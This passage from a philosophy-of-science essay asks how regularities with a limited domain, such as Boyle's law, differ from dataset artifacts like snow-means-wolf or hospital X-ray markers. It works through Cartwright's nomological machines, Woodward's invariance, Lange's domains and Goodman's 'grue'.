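In *Nomological machines and the laws they produce*, Cartwright argues that laws hold only where a "nomological machine" produces them. This is a stable enough arrangement of parts that, in a stable enough environment, behaves regularly when it operates repeatedly. For example, the gravity between the sun and a single planet keeps the planet on the ellipse Kepler described, as long as no other massive body disturbs it, a condition Cartwright calls shielding. Real orbits deviate slightly from Kepler's ellipses because other planets disturb them. In Cartwright's view, astronomers mispredicted the path of Uranus because their description of the arrangement left out Neptune.

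Pemberton and Cartwright (2014), in *Ceteris paribus laws need machines to generate them*, show why it helps to know the machine that generates a regularity. The ancient Romans knew that malaria was more common near swamps, but they blamed bad air rather than the mosquitoes that breed there. Spraying a swamp helps only if it does something like killing the mosquitoes. The Romans had found a real regularity but were wrong about when it would fail.

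The tag rule also comes from a fairly stable arrangement, in which the company keeps using the same photographer. The rule works until the company finds other suppliers, so it resembles the "shaky regularities" that Cartwright says poorly shielded machines produce. This account explains why artifacts can be reliable, but it does not rule them out as real patterns.

James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock instead ask what happens when someone changes one of the quantities in a generalisation. In their sense, an intervention sets a variable X from outside, breaks its link with whatever normally determines it, and affects other things only through X. A formula Y = f(X) is invariant if it still gives the right value of Y when interventions set X to at least two different values. Boyle's law is invariant because the pressure changes as predicted when someone pushes in a piston. "All golden spheres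 are less than a mile across" is presumably true but not invariant, because making a sphere out of gold would not keep it small. Invariance comes in degrees, and a generalisation does not have to hold under every intervention. Economists, for example, want their assumptions about rational choice to hold when prices change, but do not need them to hold after brain surgery.

Lange (2002) likewise lets the purposes of a science help to fix the domain of its laws. One example relates the number of species S of some group on an island to the island's area A:

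S = cA^z

The constants c and z depend on the group of species and the group of islands. If z is 0.25, an island 16 times as large has twice as many species. Crowded chicken farms can upset this relation, but biogeographers do not count them as exceptions because they do not study farming. Lange argues that the law would still hold if birds had organs that weakened the pull of gravity, although the laws of physics rule out such organs. A law with a narrow domain can therefore hold in imaginary cases where a law of physics would fail.

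### Grue emeralds

A limit can also be part of a word's definition. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the predicate "grue", which, as Buckner defines it, means "green before time t or blue after time t". Let t be the start of 2100. Every green emerald examined so far is also grue, so the observations fit "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue" equally well. The hypotheses imply different colors for emeralds in 2101, and if emeralds stay green, they will stop being grue at t.

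Whether a word's definition mentions a date depends on which words we start with, so the date in the definition of "grue" is not enough reason to reject it. If "bleen" means blue before t and green afterwards, someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could define "green" as grue before t and bleen afterwards. Goodman concluded that the only reason to favour "green" is that it is entrenched in the way people classify things. W. V. Quine suggested that evolution gave people a sense of which features are worth tracking, because tracking them helped their ancestors to survive. But all those ancestors lived before t, when tracking green things and tracking grue things had the same results.

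Boyle's law and "emeralds are grue" both stop holding at a boundary. Boyle's law fails because the gas changes as it becomes denser, with its molecules taking up more of the available space. The emeralds don't change at time t, but "emeralds are grue" becomes false because "grue" then applies to things of a different colour.

### Three ways to tell a limited law from an artifact

There are at least three ways to distinguish a regularity with a limited domain from an artifact. We might require that we can define the domain without mentioning the dataset, that the relation survives some interventions within the domain, or that a theory explains where the relation stops holding.

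Boyle's law, the link between grass and cows, and the hospital markers on X-rays are useful test cases. Another is a hypothetical set of pictures showing wolves on snow and huskies on grass. A classifier trained on these pictures to tell the animals apart could learn that snow means "wolf", and would then label a husky in snow as a wolf.

| Rule | Domain specified without the dataset | Survives interventions there | Theory of where it stops |
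|---|---|---|---|
| Boyle's law | Yes, gases at moderate density and pressure | Yes | Yes, the kinetic theory |
| Grass means cow | Yes, farmland where cattle graze outdoors | Partly | Yes, what cows eat and how farmers keep them |
| Snow means wolf, not husky | No | No | Only an account of how someone chose the pictures |
| One hospital's marker means pneumonia | Only by naming the hospitals | No | Yes, how the hospitals' patients and labels differ |

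The domain of the grass rule has to be wider than pasture and include places such as roads, woods and farmyards. In a pasture, nearly every picture shows grass, with or without a cow, so grass would not help pick out the cows. The snow rule has no obvious domain of this kind. Where people race sledges, most of the animals on snow may well be huskies, so the rule would usually be wrong.

The marker shows how easily a description can meet the requirement about domains in name only. "X-rays from these two hospitals in these years" lists a dataset's sources without mentioning the dataset. Dennett's objection to private codebooks suggests a stricter requirement, that the description should use general terms that also apply to new cases. Anyone with a pressure gauge can check whether an unfamiliar container of gas is within the domain of Boyle's law, but a list of two hospitals provides no way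 to decide whether the rule will work at a third.

Interventions partly support the link between grass and cows as a claim about where cows live, but not as a claim about what makes an animal a cow. If a farmer sows grass on a ploughed field, cows may follow, and if drought kills the grass, the farmer may move them. But pasting grass into a photograph of a horse does not change which animal it shows.

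The marker fails more clearly. If the two hospitals in the pneumonia study exchanged markers, patients' health would not change, but the share of images with Mount Sinai's old marker that show pneumonia would fall from 34 per cent to about 1 per cent.

The same requirement also excludes some useful patterns. A falling barometer is often followed by a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand does not cause one, because low air pressure causes both the fall and the storm. The marker is similar, since the hospital accounts for both the marker and the rate of pneumonia. The two patterns differ in degree, because the barometer's link with storms survives far more changes in the background. It holds in many countries and for barometers from any maker, while the marker's link would disappear if the hospital changed its supplier.

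Requiring a theory that explains where the rule stops holding is too lenient if any theory will do. Researchers have explained why pneumonia rates differed between the hospitals, and if every artifact has causes, as McAllister argues, someone could in principle explain any artifact's limits. The requirement is too strict if someone must already have found the theory. Robert Boyle published his law in the seventeenth century, long before physicists could explain its limits, and their explanation did not make the law real.

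A better test is whether facts about the subject itself explain both why the rule works and where it stops working. The motion and size of molecules explain both for Boyle's law. The texture rule also passes, because biology explains why elephants have wrinkled skin and why bronze elephants need not. The diet of cows largely explains why grass predicts cows, although photographers' choices may strengthen the link. The snow rule fails because whether it works in the collection depends on someone's choice of pictures, not on how wolves differ from huskies.

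The marker falls in between, because its link with pneumonia comes partly from how ill the patients were and partly from the hospitals' labelling and equipment. Its classification also depends on the subject. In a study of how hospitals differ, the marker would be legitimate evidence, because labelling habits and equipment would be part of the subject.

### "Within this dataset" as a domain

Someone who thinks artifacts are real patterns could reply that a dataset is also a domain, so the tag rule can be real within a set of 1,000 photographs just as Boyle's law can be real at moderate pressures.

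*Pattern Ontologies At Work* gives this reply some support. For Andersen, a pattern needs only conditions for identifying its instances and a tolerance for noise, so both "grue" and "every third car that drives past a given intersection" count. Critics think such examples are fatal to any account of what exists that is based on patterns. Andersen answers that the rules of chess allow a player to lose on purpose, and nobody thinks this is a fault in the rules. Andersen judges a pattern by whether it is useful in combination with others. Ecologists can reason from the number of predators to the number of prey because the patterns they use fit together. A vocabulary of grue-like words can match this only by copying an existing vocabulary and distorting it systematically.

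On this view the tag rule is a pattern, and it has some uses, such as cleaning the collection or predicting how a classifier will score on it. But accepting the dataset as a domain has several drawbacks.

One drawback of limiting the domain to exactly these 1,000 labelled photographs is that there are no further cases to predict. Widening it to "pictures collected in the same way" would allow predictions about new pictures. But the domain would then be a process in the world, involving a photographer and a company, and the rule could turn out to be wrong about it.

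With the narrower domain, no new picture could count against the rule, because every new picture would fall outside the domain by definition. The restriction excuses every failure in advance, whereas Lange's runner had to invent a new excuse after each one.

Treating the dataset as the whole domain also makes it harder to tell a stable pattern from luck. Lange gives the example of a basket in which all the fruit happens to be red. A green apple would not have turned red if someone had put it there. Similarly, a 7 in the file name may match all ten labels in a small dataset by chance. The tag rule is better because the photographer's habits support it. But those habits exist outside the photographs, so we cannot appeal to them on this view.

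Finally, the restricted pattern can't be used as people intended. A rule that applies only to a company's old photographs doesn't help a driver who wants to know whether there is a cow on the road. Defining a new word would not help either. Suppose we call a picture "gow" if it is in the collection and shows grass, or is outside the collection and shows a cow. "Gow pictures show cows" then has some exceptions inside the collection and none outside it, but nobody can apply the rule to a new picture without already being able to recognise a cow.
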